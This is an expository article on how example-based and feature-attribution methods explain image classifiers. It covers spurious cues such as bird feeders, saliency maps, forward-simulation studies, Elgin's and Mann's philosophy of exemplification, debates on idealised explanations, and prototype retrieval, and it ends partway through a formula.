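# Example-based and feature-attribution explanations of neural networks

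## What the methods explain and what they show

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights on example data until the program's answers are mostly right, and no engineer writes the rules it ends up following. People use explanation methods to find out why a network gave a certain answer or what it has learned in general. For networks that work on images, many of these methods produce images as explanations. A method may retrieve real photographs from the data, mark the parts of one photograph that mattered, or synthesise a new image that produces a strong response in the network. The viewer still has to work out which features of the image explain the network's behaviour.

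### Classifiers, layers and units

An image classifier takes in the colour values of an image's pixels and puts out one number for every class on a fixed list: one for "robin", one for "fireboat", and so on. This number is the class score, or logit, and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest one. A final step, the softmax, converts the scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

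$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

The difference between a class's score and its probability matters for explanation. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on synthesising images, treats the scores as the evidence for each class and the probabilities as how likely each class is given all that evidence. The probability of "robin" rises if an image gains evidence for a robin or loses evidence for the other classes. A network may therefore give "robin" a very high probability even when the image contains little evidence for it.

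Between the pixels and the scores lie the layers. A layer consists of neurons, and a single neuron does very little: it takes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and, in many image networks, replaces a negative result with zero. What comes out for a given image is the neuron's activation. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, repeat the same neuron at every position in the image, and the whole set of copies makes up a channel. "Unit" is a general word for a neuron, a channel or a direction, where a direction means some fixed weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. (Many papers call a direction a "feature", which invites confusion with features of the image, such as a red breast.)

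Some neurons respond to things people can name. For *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, mostly in an image classifier called InceptionV1. In an early layer they found neurons that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, each responding most strongly to its own orientation. When they rotated an image that activated one of these neurons, the activation faded and the neuron for the next orientation became active.

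Another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues concluded that these do not share some subtle feature, because images synthesised to activate the neuron contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than a blend of them. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things like this is called polysemantic. The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature across many neurons, so that each neuron helps represent several features. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, likens such a network to a compressed version of a much larger one in which every neuron represents a single feature. A polysemantic neuron is hard to explain on its own because no short description of it is true.

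A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the compression. It is a second network, which learns from the activations of the first. Write $x$ for the activations of one layer on one input. In the standard form, as *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets it out, an encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list of numbers, $h = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$, where $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original from that list, $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}h + b_{\text{dec}}$. Training minimises

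$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction, and the right-hand term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises activity in $h$. The second penalty pushes most entries of $h$ to zero for any one input, so the few active ones have to carry the information. Ideally, each entry then stands for one thing, such as cat faces, and researchers can explain these entries instead of neurons. The technique began with language models. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes its spread to vision transformers, a newer design that cuts an image into patches, where the entries represent object parts and textures.

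The units a sparse autoencoder finds depend partly on the researcher's choices, such as the autoencoder's size. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes feature splitting, in which one broad unit in a small autoencoder is replaced in a larger one by several narrower units with little overlap. A unit for birds might split into separate units for robins, gulls and owls. It is not obvious which autoencoder's units researchers should explain.

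### An invented robin classifier and a real hummingbird

Suppose a classifier for garden birds has learned two cues for "robin", a reddish breast and a garden feeder. It learned the second because many of the robin photographs in its training data show a feeder. Its users don't know that it relies on the feeder, and they are unlikely to find out from its accuracy, because their test photographs come from similar gardens, where feeders usually have robins on them.

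Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, found a very similar case in classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. A bird feeder is visible in 15% of the training images for "hummingbird", and another 15% show part of one. Four ImageNet classifiers gave the label "hummingbird" to photographs of feeders with no hummingbird. Some of these photographs showed bees on the feeder, even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class. The researchers kept only photographs on which all four classifiers agreed, so their collection proves that a feeder alone can be enough to produce the label but gives little evidence of how often it is.

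People can ask at least three different questions about the robin classifier, and the answers may differ. A birdwatcher may want to know why it classified a particular photograph as a robin. If the photograph has no feeder in it, a good answer will not mention feeders. A buyer may want to know what the classifier treats as a robin in general. That question is about the class as the model has learned it rather than the actual bird, so a true answer has to include the feeder. An engineer may want to know what one unit inside the network responds to. If it responds to feeders, she can't conclude from that alone that it matters for classifying robins, because the unit may have a large effect on the robin score or none.

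The birdwatcher is asking for a local explanation, which concerns a specific decision, and the buyer for a global one, which concerns the model's general behaviour. These are common terms, and *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) uses them this way. The engineer's question does not fit either term very well.

### What the viewer sees

Example-based methods retrieve real data items and show them whole. The items retrieved depend on what is being explained. For one prediction, a method may retrieve the training photographs most similar to the input. For a class, it may retrieve a few typical members, and for a unit, its top-activating examples, the images that activate the unit more than nearly everything else in a dataset. A user of the robin classifier might get nine photographs of robins, four of them with a feeder. The feeders are visible, but nothing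 directs her attention to them, and since she expects a robin classifier to respond to robins, she will probably look at the birds. Poché and colleagues give a simpler example of the same problem. If two items are both red and round, a person may think the model found them similar because of their colour when it used their shape.

Top-activating examples for the engineer's feeder unit would raise a related problem, because most would show small birds as well as feeders. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) treats such images as correlational evidence because they show what accompanies a high activation.

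A saliency map marks the parts of one image that contributed to an output, usually with a coloured overlay. If a classifier identifies robins partly by the feeders in their photographs, a good map of a robin at a feeder would colour both the bird's breast and the feeder, directly warning the user of this reliance. A map of a photograph without a feeder would not reveal it. A map also shows only where the important features are, so the user can see that the feeder's plastic tube mattered but must guess whether the classifier relied on its colour, its shape or the seed inside it.

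Activation maximisation starts from noise or plain grey and changes the pixels step by step to raise the activation of a chosen unit or a class score. For the robin score, the result might be a patchwork of orange-red areas and bits of feeder, with no whole bird or particular garden. A feeder in such an image suggests that feeders raise the score, because it was produced by the optimisation and not included by chance in a photograph. But the image might show only the red breast, or the user might not recognise the fragments as parts of a feeder.

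Neuhaus and colleagues combined these methods. They split each class score into components. For each component under review, they showed a human labeller an image synthesised from a grey starting image, the five training images of the class with the highest values for that component, and a heatmap for each of these images. The labeller called a component spurious only if the synthesised image showed mainly an object that did not belong to the class, the five training images consistently showed that object too, and the heatmaps lay mostly off the class object. The synthesised image for one hummingbird component contained a feeder and no hummingbird. After a second person checked the labels, 322 spurious components remained, in 233 ImageNet classes. The researchers thought the components and their training images would in principle have been enough to spot these cues, and valued the synthesised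 image mainly for judging how much harm a cue could do on its own.

### Two divisions that cross

The literature sorts these methods in two ways, and the results do not match.

| Explanation | What the viewer sees | Real or synthetic data | Example or attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved example | Whole real items | Real | Example |
| Saliency map | One real item with parts marked | Real | Attribution |
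| Activation maximisation | A made item | Synthetic | Example |

Sorting explanations by the origin of their data groups saliency maps with retrieved examples, since both show real photographs. Origin matters to Poché and colleagues, whose survey leaves out generated examples, partly because people need realistic images to interpret and generated ones are often implausible. *Feature Visualization* sorts by form instead. It treats searching a dataset and optimising an image from scratch as two ways to get an example, and separates both from attribution, which identifies the part of an example responsible for the network's response. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, draw the same line more strictly. They limit attribution to splitting a single prediction into contributions from each input feature, which excludes example-based explanation.

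Both divisions matter to the user in the robin example. A real photograph contains whatever was in front of the camera, including the lawn and fence, while a synthesised image may look like nothing the classifier will ever be given. An attribution gives her more help than an example in finding the parts of the image that count. The table doesn't include attributions over synthetic images, but Neuhaus and colleagues produced some by drawing heatmaps over their synthesised images.

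The word "attribution" can be confusing, because training-data attribution scores training items rather than parts of an input. The viewer sees retrieved examples, in the form of whole photographs. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) describes what each kind of attribution omits. A saliency map can highlight a zebra's stripes without showing which training images led the model to use them, while training-data attribution can identify an influential training image without showing which region of it had the influence.

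### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computes, whether or not people find it convincing. The robin classifier uses the feeder, so a saliency map that highlighted only the red breast would be wrong, though nearly everyone would accept it. A map that highlighted the feeder would look like a fault in the method. Bacha and George note that some saliency methods produce similar maps even after experimenters replace the model's parameters with random ones, so a sensible-looking map is weak evidence of faithfulness.

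Forward simulation is one way to test whether a person has learned anything from an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim defined it in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). A person receives an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Someone who understands the robin classifier should predict "robin" for an empty feeder. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to single units in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They gave people reference images for a unit and asked which of two new images would activate it strongly.

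Hase and Bansal point out in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) that many explanations directly reveal the model's output, which spoils the test because participants can just read off the answer. They asked people to predict the model's output on edited versions of an input. For the robin, an edited version might be the same photograph with the feeder painted out.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used forward simulation to measure how much unfaithful explanations impair people's ability to predict an AI's answers. Their 200 participants looked at curves overlaid with heatmaps and predicted whether an AI would put each curve in class A or class B. Each curve contained a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) among random ups and downs of similar size. The AI was a simulation that always followed this rule, so the researchers knew where a correct heatmap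 belonged. They could then shift the heatmap to cover only 85%, 70% or 55% of the right region without changing how it looked. Each participant saw one level of correctness throughout, in 20 practice trials that revealed the AI's answer and 20 test trials that did not.

People shown fully correct heatmaps predicted 69% of the AI's answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. At 85% correctness they predicted 62.5%, but this difference is too uncertain to interpret. At the two lowest levels of correctness they predicted 54.4% and 52.5%. In the fully correct group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the two lowest groups, 40% and 37% still agreed, even though their predictions were barely better than guesses.

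Even with correct heatmaps, 28 of 51 people predicted fewer than 80% of the answers. A heatmap in this task, much like a saliency map over a feeder, showed where the AI's evidence was but not what it was, so participants had to find the rule about peaks and valleys themselves. Of the 23 who reached 80%, only 12 could state the rule. Nine described a different one and two reported no pattern. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that an abstract shape is hard to put into words, so some of the nine may have understood more than they wrote. But people can also predict correctly for the wrong reason. A user who believes that the robin classifier relies on lawns will predict its answers quite well as long as lawns and feeders appear in the same photographs.

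## How an example gives access to features it shares with its target

A user who thinks the robin classifier relies on lawns has seen suitable photographs but picked out the wrong feature. The philosopher Catherine Elgin has worked out in detail how people can learn from an example about things beyond it, and where they can go wrong. Her fullest account is the 2017 book *True Enough*, which builds on Nelson Goodman's *Languages of Art* (1968). Goodman treated the use of examples as a mark of art, and Elgin argued in *Making Manifest* (2011) that it matters just as much in science. In 2024 the philosopher Sara Mann applied Elgin's account to the images used to explain image classifiers.

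### Having a feature and referring to it

A paint card has the colour it represents, so a customer can see the colour without needing a description. Elgin calls having a feature "instantiation", and holds that a thing can exemplify only features it instantiates. A piece of herringbone tweed can therefore serve as a tailor's sample of herringbone, but a piece of seersucker can't, even if the tailor labels it "herringbone".

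People can make one thing denote another just by agreeing that it does. Someone at dinner describing a robin's flight can say "let this pencil be the robin", and the pencil then stands for the robin without showing what robins are like. If the pencil were the orange-red of a robin's breast, the speaker could also use it as an example of that colour, because the pencil has that colour.

An example must also refer to the feature it has, which means that people use it as a symbol for that feature. A paint card has a weight and a place in the rack, but nobody takes it as an example of those. Pointing can be enough to establish this reference. Elgin describes a naturalist who points to a plant in the woods as an example of poison ivy. The plant already had shiny leaves, and his pointing made it an example of them. Mann imagines a photograph of a robin in a birch tree that is an example of the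 class "robin" in one setting and only of "birch" in another. With explanation methods, the user's question normally determines which feature an example refers to. If she asked why the classifier outputs "robin", she will take the images she receives as examples of that class.

An object exemplifies a feature when it has the feature and refers to it. It also refers indirectly to everything else that has the feature. Elgin says that the example typifies the set of all things with that feature, written $\{x : F(x)\}$ for a feature $F$. A customer can learn about a wall from a small paint card because the painted wall will belong to the same set.

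An example exemplifies only some of its features. A tailor's swatch is usually square and frayed at the edges, but these features are inert, meaning that the swatch has them without exemplifying them. The exemplified features need not be the most noticeable ones. Elgin imagines a safety inspection in which a very noisy manufacturing process exemplifies a barely detectable weakness to sabotage.

Some features help the viewer without being part of the message, and Elgin calls these scaffolding. For example, Roger Tory Peterson's field guides to birds use small arrows to point to the marks of each species. The arrows only direct the reader's eye and do not represent any part of the bird. In Mann's analysis, the coloured overlay of a saliency map is also scaffolding.

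### What a viewer has to work out

Viewers have to interpret an example by working out which features it exemplifies and which other cases share those features.

Even a piece of cloth has no fixed set of features that it exemplifies. Elgin points out that one swatch might exemplify herringbone in general, a particular brown and blue herringbone, or a good material for potholders. A photograph of a robin is at least as ambiguous. If the user correctly guesses that the breast matters, the classifier might still be responding to its exact shade, to any reddish patch, or to a reddish patch above a pale one.

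An example's scope is how far the features it exemplifies extend. A user who knows that a photograph exemplifies a reddish breast can group it with other images of reddish breasts, but she doesn't yet know whether that group is all the images the classifier calls "robin", the typical ones or a small minority. As Mann notes, she usually can't tell from the picture itself, because the answer depends on how the method chose it. Elgin makes the same point about opinion polls. Saying that a poll represents everyone who shares its respondents' opinions is true but useless. The claim that it represents likely voters is useful but could be false, and a pollster reduces that risk by sampling well. Showing the nine photographs with the highest robin scores is like polling a party's keenest supporters, and a user who takes them for typical members of the class may be badly wrong.

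Elgin uses the term "stage setting" for anything that makes an example easier to interpret. An expert can point to the relevant feature, or put a robin beside a red-breasted flycatcher to make the differences stand out. The expert can also choose a specimen in which the feature is prominent, or make one with few other noticeable features. Elgin's illustration is the brilliant blue glow of a nuclear reactor. A paint company could in principle send its customers to look at one, but they will learn the colour more easily from a card. Customers also know from experience how paint cards work, whereas someone who has never seen a saliency map has no such experience to rely on.

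An example can mislead even someone who reads it correctly, as a picture of a robin with a blue breast would. A reader can also misinterpret a good example, for instance by concluding from a picture in a field guide that robins are flat.

### Samples and exemplars

Mann asks her readers to imagine someone who wants to know how birdwatchers recognise a species. A photograph shows him an untypical bird with several unfamiliar birds around it. A field guide shows him a drawing of a typical bird that brings out its distinguishing marks and leaves out the rest. She calls examples like the photograph samples and examples like the drawing exemplars. A sample is easy to misread. An exemplar is one that somebody has designed or chosen to suit the viewer's purpose and to reduce the risk of misreading. (Elgin uses "exemplar" for anything that exemplifies, so the contrast is Mann's own.)

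Peterson defended drawings for much the same reasons. He wrote that a photograph depends on the light, the angle and luck, while an artist can remove clutter and show the important marks clearly. Mann does not conclude that an exemplar has to be artificial, since a real photograph may be clear enough. Samples and exemplars also differ in degree, and enough stage setting can turn one into the other.

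She lists five properties that an exemplar should have:

1. It points up the features it exemplifies, for instance with arrows or contrasts.
2. It plays down inert features. Leaving them out is often best but not always possible, because a "colourless" shape on white paper is simply a white shape.
3. Its scope is clear. If developers trained a skin cancer classifier mostly on images of light-skinned people, a picture that exemplifies its "melanoma" class may not show how it treats darker skin, and users need to know that.
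4. The features it exemplifies are relevant to the user's purpose. These are often the most influential ones, but an auditor may need to see a minor feature that the classifier shouldn't be using at all.
5. People can make sense of those features well enough to find them in new images.

By these criteria, she considers synthesised images closer to exemplars than retrieved photographs or saliency maps are. She also accepts that some targets can't be exemplified by any manageable set of pictures. Classes as mixed as "animal" or "fruit" may be among them.

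Mann argues that a good example is valuable because it can supply part of the ability to reason about similar or hypothetical cases, which many philosophers connect with understanding. Someone who sees that a picture exemplifies a reddish breast, and who knows the picture's scope, can judge whether a new image belongs with it. This understanding comes in degrees. A user who judges ordinary robin photographs correctly but fails on odd ones may understand enough for her purposes.

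This makes the account testable, because people judge new cases in forward simulation. It also suggests caution about asking them to explain their judgements. According to Elgin, an example can exemplify something that nobody has a word for. A choreographer may demonstrate a movement too subtle to describe and say only "do this, not that". A dancer who copies the movement correctly has learned it. Some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted well without stating the rule, and they may have learned it too.

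### What the photograph shares

Elgin's account explains well how a photograph of a robin can inform someone about the thousands of other photographs that also show a red breast. But the user wants to know what the classifier relies on, and the classifier itself doesn't have that feature, so it is not obvious what the photograph and the classifier have in common.

Mann avoids part of this difficulty by taking the target to be a class of images, the ones that the classifier labels "robin". These do share visible features with the example. She also requires an explanation to specify a dependency between image features and the class, so the example should exemplify features that the classifier actually uses. Sharing a feature with the members of the class doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that, in a collection of garden photographs, every picture with a reddish breast also contains a feeder and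 every picture with a feeder also contains a reddish breast. Within the collection,

$$\{x : x \text{ shows a reddish breast}\} = \{x : x \text{ shows a feeder}\}.$$

When every photograph in a class shows both a robin's breast and a feeder, an example that exemplifies the breast typifies the same photographs as one that exemplifies the feeder. Both are accurate about what the photographs have in common, even if the classifier uses only the feeder. An explanation can therefore be unfaithful to the model even when its example has the feature it seems to exemplify and shares it with every member of the class. To separate the two features, the user needs photographs that show only one of them, such as an empty feeder or a robin in a wood.

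Elgin's theory contains a partial answer, because she allows examples to exemplify relational features, which a thing has through its connection to something else. One of her cases is a 1971 work by the artist Alighiero Boetti with two panels in almost identical reds. Guzzi painted its motorcycles in one of these reds, and its rival Gilera used the other. On the reading Elgin adopts, the panels exemplify the two brands and, through them, the rivalry. Viewers could not see this from the paint alone, but each panel carries the name and code number of its red.

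Photographs also have relational features. For example, it might be true of a picture that the classifier would stop labeling it "robin" if someone painted out the feeder. The picture has this feature only because of how the classifier works, and many other pictures may share it. So a photograph can be an instance of the classifier's reliance on feeders, even though that general reliance is a fact about the classifier.

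However, the photograph does not show that reliance. A customer can see a card's colour by looking at the card, but nobody can tell from a photograph alone that its label depends on the feeder. Showing this would require the original, a copy edited to remove the feeder, and the classifier's answer to each. The pair would exemplify the dependence in Elgin's full sense, because it would be an instance of the label changing with the feeder. A user who sees only the original can use it to recognise the same feature in other images, but she has to trust that the method picked out a feature the model uses.

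Mann suggests that a heatmap with different colours can exemplify how much each region influenced the answer. But a red patch represents more influence than a blue one only if a colour key assigns it more. This makes the colours more like the pencil than the paint card, because they denote an amount of influence that a viewer can't confirm by looking at them.

### Unfamiliar and abstract features

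Even a perfectly accurate explanation method would be little help if networks relied on features that people can't recognise. Adversarial examples suggest that they sometimes do. An adversarial example is typically a photograph that a classifier labelled correctly until someone altered it very slightly. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but the classifier gives it a different and apparently random label. A viewer who can't see what in the pixels produced that label doesn't know what to look for in the next image.

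Mann replies with two studies of how people see such images. Elsayed and colleagues found in 2018 that some adversarial images also fool people who have little time to look at them. In 2019 Zhou and Firestone showed people adversarial images with a restricted choice of labels, and the participants could predict which label the machine had chosen. Both results count against the idea that networks see in a wholly alien way. But they don't meet Mann's own standard for a feature that people can make sense of, because neither task asked people to pick out the feature at work and find it in a new image. Someone who mislabels an image after a glimpse has reacted to whatever misled the classifier without being able to point to it. With only a few labels to choose from, people may find the right one from a faint resemblance.

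Her other evidence comes from inside networks. Bau and colleagues reported in 2020 that some units correspond to familiar things such as snow, houses and ovens. Others are polysemantic or match no human concept. People may still be able to learn an unfamiliar feature. Schubert and colleagues found neurons that respond when one side of an image region has fine detail and the other has coarse detail. People don't sort objects by this feature in daily life, but it isn't hard to grasp after a few pictures.

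It is unclear how many of a network's features are like this. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists which features AI systems discover and use as an open problem in its field. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, expects that many would look arbitrary to people even if researchers identified them exactly. Mann's last reply is that if the features are unintelligible, other kinds of explanation will probably fail too. That seems right for explanations of why an image received its label. But a few adversarial images can still be useful, because they show a user how easily a small change can make the classifier mislabel an image.

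Cameron Buckner's work on convolutional networks suggests a different obstacle, which is that the features may be too abstract to picture. He argues that these networks learn to ignore what he calls nuisance factors, such as an object's size, pose, position and rotation. A network's representation of "robin" would then include no particular pose, but every picture of a robin shows one, so it seems no picture could exemplify what the network has learned.

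Mann concedes that any picture of an abstract representation will be inaccurate, but says that it can still exemplify the abstract feature. A drawing can exemplify having a beak even though the beak must point in some direction, as long as the viewer treats the direction as irrelevant. Ordinary teaching uses examples in the same way. Elgin mentions that the conjugation of the French verb "parler" can exemplify the pattern of regular "-er" verbs. A student needs some verb to see the pattern, and she learns to disregard that this one means "to speak".

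The reply refutes the claim that abstract features can't be exemplified, but it also shows how much the viewer needs to know. The French student's teacher tells her that the pattern is regular, while a person looking at a picture of one left-facing robin can't tell whether the direction matters to the classifier. Several pictures with different poses would help, since a feature that varies across them probably doesn't matter to the classifier. They wouldn't help with a feature that they all happen to share.

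### Choosing an example before understanding the target

An ornithologist can choose a good picture of a robin because she already knows what robins look like. If choosing a good example always required such knowledge, people could learn from examples only what someone else already understood. Nobody yet has such knowledge of a newly trained network.

Elgin argues that some examples are sources of new knowledge. A mining inspector collects air from a shaft to find out which gases are in it. He needs to know how to take a sample properly and whether the air at that depth is like the air elsewhere in the mine, but he doesn't need to know beforehand what the sample will exemplify. Mann applies this to research on neural networks. Cammarata and colleagues could study about 10,000 neurons in one image classifier, partly through activation maximisation, without knowing in advance what any of the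 neurons responded to.

The comparison with mine air works well for finding examples but less well for presenting them. An automatic procedure can collect a unit's top-activating images even if nobody understands the unit, but those images are samples in Mann's sense. To turn them into exemplars, someone has to add arrows or remove clutter, which requires a view about which features matter. Similarly, the inspector learns nothing from a jar of air until he has an instrument that measures the gases.

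Saliency methods and activation maximisation are meant to be such instruments. They compute what to highlight or include from the model itself, so the person who runs them doesn't have to know the answer first. This removes the circularity only if the instrument works, and researchers need an independent way to check that. Olah and colleagues could do this for their curve neurons by rotating an image and seeing whether the activation faded.

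### Explanations that are partly false

A field guide's drawing of a robin is false in places. No actual robin has exactly that outline, and the artist has left out marks that many robins have. Elgin thinks such departures from the truth can help people understand. In the paper *True Enough*, Elgin (2004) describes scientific models and idealisations as "felicitous falsehoods", which diverge from the facts but exemplify features they share with the facts, and so give people access to those features. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Elgin (2022) also argues that scientists ought to neglect some details, because too much information hides the pattern.

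This matters for neural networks because every explanation simple enough to follow leaves out or distorts most of what the network does. According to a long tradition in the philosophy of science, an explanation must be true. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argued that nobody can meet this condition for the decisions of a deep network, and that researchers should aim for understanding instead. He draws on Elgin and uses a subway map as one illustration. The map misplaces the tunnels and alters the distances, but it must show the right lines, stations and intersections to be useful.

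Philosophers who hold that understanding requires truth have a good example, which Páez takes from Duncan Pritchard. A man who believes that vandals burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring, plainly doesn't understand why it burned down. Páez replies with an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to explain why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly false, yet it would be strange to say that she can't understand the collapse. Both intuitions seem sound, and they are compatible because the errors in Newton's theory are far too small to affect the bridge, while the man is wrong about what caused the fire. Like the man's belief, a heatmap that highlights the robin's breast when the classifier used the feeder misidentifies the cause.

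Fleisher addresses a more specific charge, which he calls the rationalisation objection. Many explanation methods build a second, simpler model to approximate the original. LIME, for example, greys out portions of a photograph, records how the classifier's answers change, and fits a simple weighted sum that gives roughly the same answers for images close to the original. Critics say the reasons these methods produce are plausible but made up. In Fleisher's version of their argument, the simple model computes a different function from the original and doesn't always reproduce its answers, so the simple model probably gives no significant understanding, and neither do the explanations based on it.

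Fleisher accepts the defects but denies that they rule out understanding, because successful scientific models have them too. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its amount and temperature as if the molecules never interacted. A model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. He argues that falsehoods like these make a model simple enough to follow, mark what is unimportant by setting it to zero, and isolate one pattern from many. LIME's falsehoods do the same when it greys out the parts of a photograph that hardly mattered. He admits that simplicity proves little, since anyone can write down a simple model that is wrong, and that different explanation methods often disagree about the same decision. He therefore defends what these methods could achieve in principle.

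Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood alone is no objection but asks for a test of which falsehoods are acceptable. She sets the gas law beside a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution from 2021. To save computation, that model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. It therefore put too much of the blame on farms, and its makers later removed the assumption. One test that Sullivan takes from the philosophy of science permits distortion only of things that make no difference to the result. Physicists can check this for gases by adding back what the simple law omits:

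$$\frac{PV}{nRT} = 1 + B\,\frac{n}{V} + C\left(\frac{n}{V}\right)^2 + \cdots$$

The terms with $B$ and $C$ correct for interactions between molecules. At low pressure, $n/V$ is small and the corrections nearly vanish, so omitting them is harmless. At high pressure they are too large to omit, so physicists switch to another equation.

Sullivan concludes that leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations often fail as idealisations. That result depends on how strict the test is. Fleisher allows an explanation to suppress things that make a difference if that lets people see the pattern they care about, and says that LIME does this. The strict test would count that as a failure. His looser standard fits the bat model better, but it needs some account of which real influences a user can safely ignore. For explanations of a classifier, experiments can supply part of that account.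 Although researchers can't rerun the evolution of bats, they can restore the greyed-out parts of a photograph one at a time and see how the score changes.

Páez later rejected the comparison with idealisation for very simple stand-in models, such as short lists of rules, although he still thinks that they help people. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* points out that many different simple models can fit a complex one equally well, so there is no basis for claiming that any of them has isolated the factors that make the difference. Páez describes a study in which Jung and colleagues used 165,000 court cases to derive a rule for releasing defendants before trial, based only on age and previous failures to appear. The rule performed as well as a complex model trained on 64 features, but this does not show that the complex model relied mainly on those two.

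Páez thinks a simple model is justified if it helps people use the complex model and predict what that model would do in other circumstances, and he wants user studies to confirm that it helps. He doubts that explanations of single decisions can provide this help on their own, because people who lack a general picture of the model learn only scattered correlations from them. He mentions in passing that examples are easier for non-experts but, citing Mann, adds that people are prone to misread them.

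Judging explanations by their use also has a drawback. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, regards the loss of truth as a threat to the objectivity of explanations, though one that nobody can entirely avoid. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes how, in practice, designers can end up with faithful explanations that nobody can use, or with helpful stories that have little to do with what the model did.

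How much falsehood is tolerable depends on what the explanation is for. A picture that exemplifies the red breast and omits the feeder may serve a birdwatcher who only wants to predict the classifier's answers in her own garden, but not a buyer who plans to use the classifier in woodland. Some people need the true reason even if a false one would let them predict just as well. Fleisher defends useful falsehoods but makes an exception for a lender that tells an applicant his income was too low when the decision rested on something else. That lender has not given the applicant the explanation it owes him.

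## Real examples retrieved from the data

Everything in a real photograph was once in front of a camera, so it avoids the inaccuracies of a drawing in a field guide. But a dataset may hold thousands of robin photographs, and a method has to pick a few. There are four common rules for picking them.

| Rule | What it ranks images by | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Distance from the input, usually measured inside the network | What does the classifier treat as similar to this photograph? |
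| Prototypes | How well a small set stands in for a whole collection | What do images of this class usually look like? |
| Top-activating examples | Activation of one unit | What does this unit respond to most strongly? |
| Influence | The effect on an output of having trained on the image | Which training images led the classifier to this answer? |

The same photograph could rank first under all four rules but mean something different under each, so a user who doesn't know which rule was used can't tell what the photograph means.

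### Neighbours in the model's own space

A program that looks for similar images needs a measure of distance. It could compare pixels, but then two photographs of one robin taken from slightly different spots might count as very different, while a robin and an orange on the same lawn might count as close. Poché and colleagues note that distances between raw inputs tell people about the data and little about the model. One remedy, proposed by Caruana and colleagues, is to compare the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the class scores. If $h(x)$ is the list of these activations for an image $x$, the distance between two images is

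$$d(x, x') = \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert_2$$

and the explanation consists of the $k$ training images with the smallest distance from the input.

This layer is a sensible choice because most classifiers compute the score for a class $c$ as a weighted sum of its activations, $s_c(x) = w_c \cdot h(x) + b_c$. It follows that

$$|s_c(x) - s_c(x')| \le \lVert w_c \rVert_2 \; d(x, x'),$$

so two images that lie close enough together must get similar scores. The reverse doesn't hold. One image may get its robin score from a red breast and another from a feeder, and the two may lie far apart. A user who sees only the neighbours of a robin in a wood may never find out about the feeders.

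Other methods treat the two lists of activations as vectors and compare only their directions. COLE, a method by Kenny and Keane, computes a saliency map for every training image and retrieves the images whose maps are most similar to that of the image being explained. According to Poché and colleagues, it is still unclear which approach is best, so "similar according to the model" has no single meaning.

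The rule also returns $k$ images even when nothing in the training data is much like the input. If a user submits a photo of a robin in snow and the training set has no snow scenes, the neighbours may all be distant, and the user can't tell this from the pictures. Printing the distances beside them would help. Poché and colleagues also see a problem with neighbours that the classifier labels differently from the input, because they confuse a person who wants support for the answer. When the answer is wrong, though, the neighbours can be very informative. If the classifier labels an empty feeder "robin" and its nearest neighbours are all robins at feeders, the user can reasonably suspect that the classifier is relying on the feeder.

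### Prototypes and criticisms

Prototypes are a small set of real items that together represent a class or a dataset. The statisticians Bien and Tibshirani treated the choice as a covering problem in *Classification by Set Cover* (2009). Their method draws a ball of fixed radius around every candidate image, and a candidate covers the training images inside its ball. A good set of prototypes for "robin" covers most robins and few other birds, and is small. The method therefore looks for sets $P_1, \dots, P_L$, one for each class, that minimise

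$$\sum_i \xi_i + \sum_i \eta_i + \lambda \sum_{l} |P_l|.$$

Here $\xi_i$ is 1 if no prototype of image $i$'s own class covers it and 0 otherwise, $\eta_i$ counts the prototypes of other classes that cover it, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each prototype added. Researchers can test the prototypes by giving each new image the class of its nearest prototype. If many of these labels are wrong, the prototypes summarise the classes badly.

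MMD-critic, which Kim, Khanna and Koyejo introduced in 2016, compares whole distributions instead. It needs a kernel $k(x, x')$, a function that gives a high number for similar images and a low one for dissimilar images. For $m$ prototypes $z$ and $n$ data items $x$, the squared maximum mean discrepancy is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(z_i, z_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(z_i, x_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, x_j).$$

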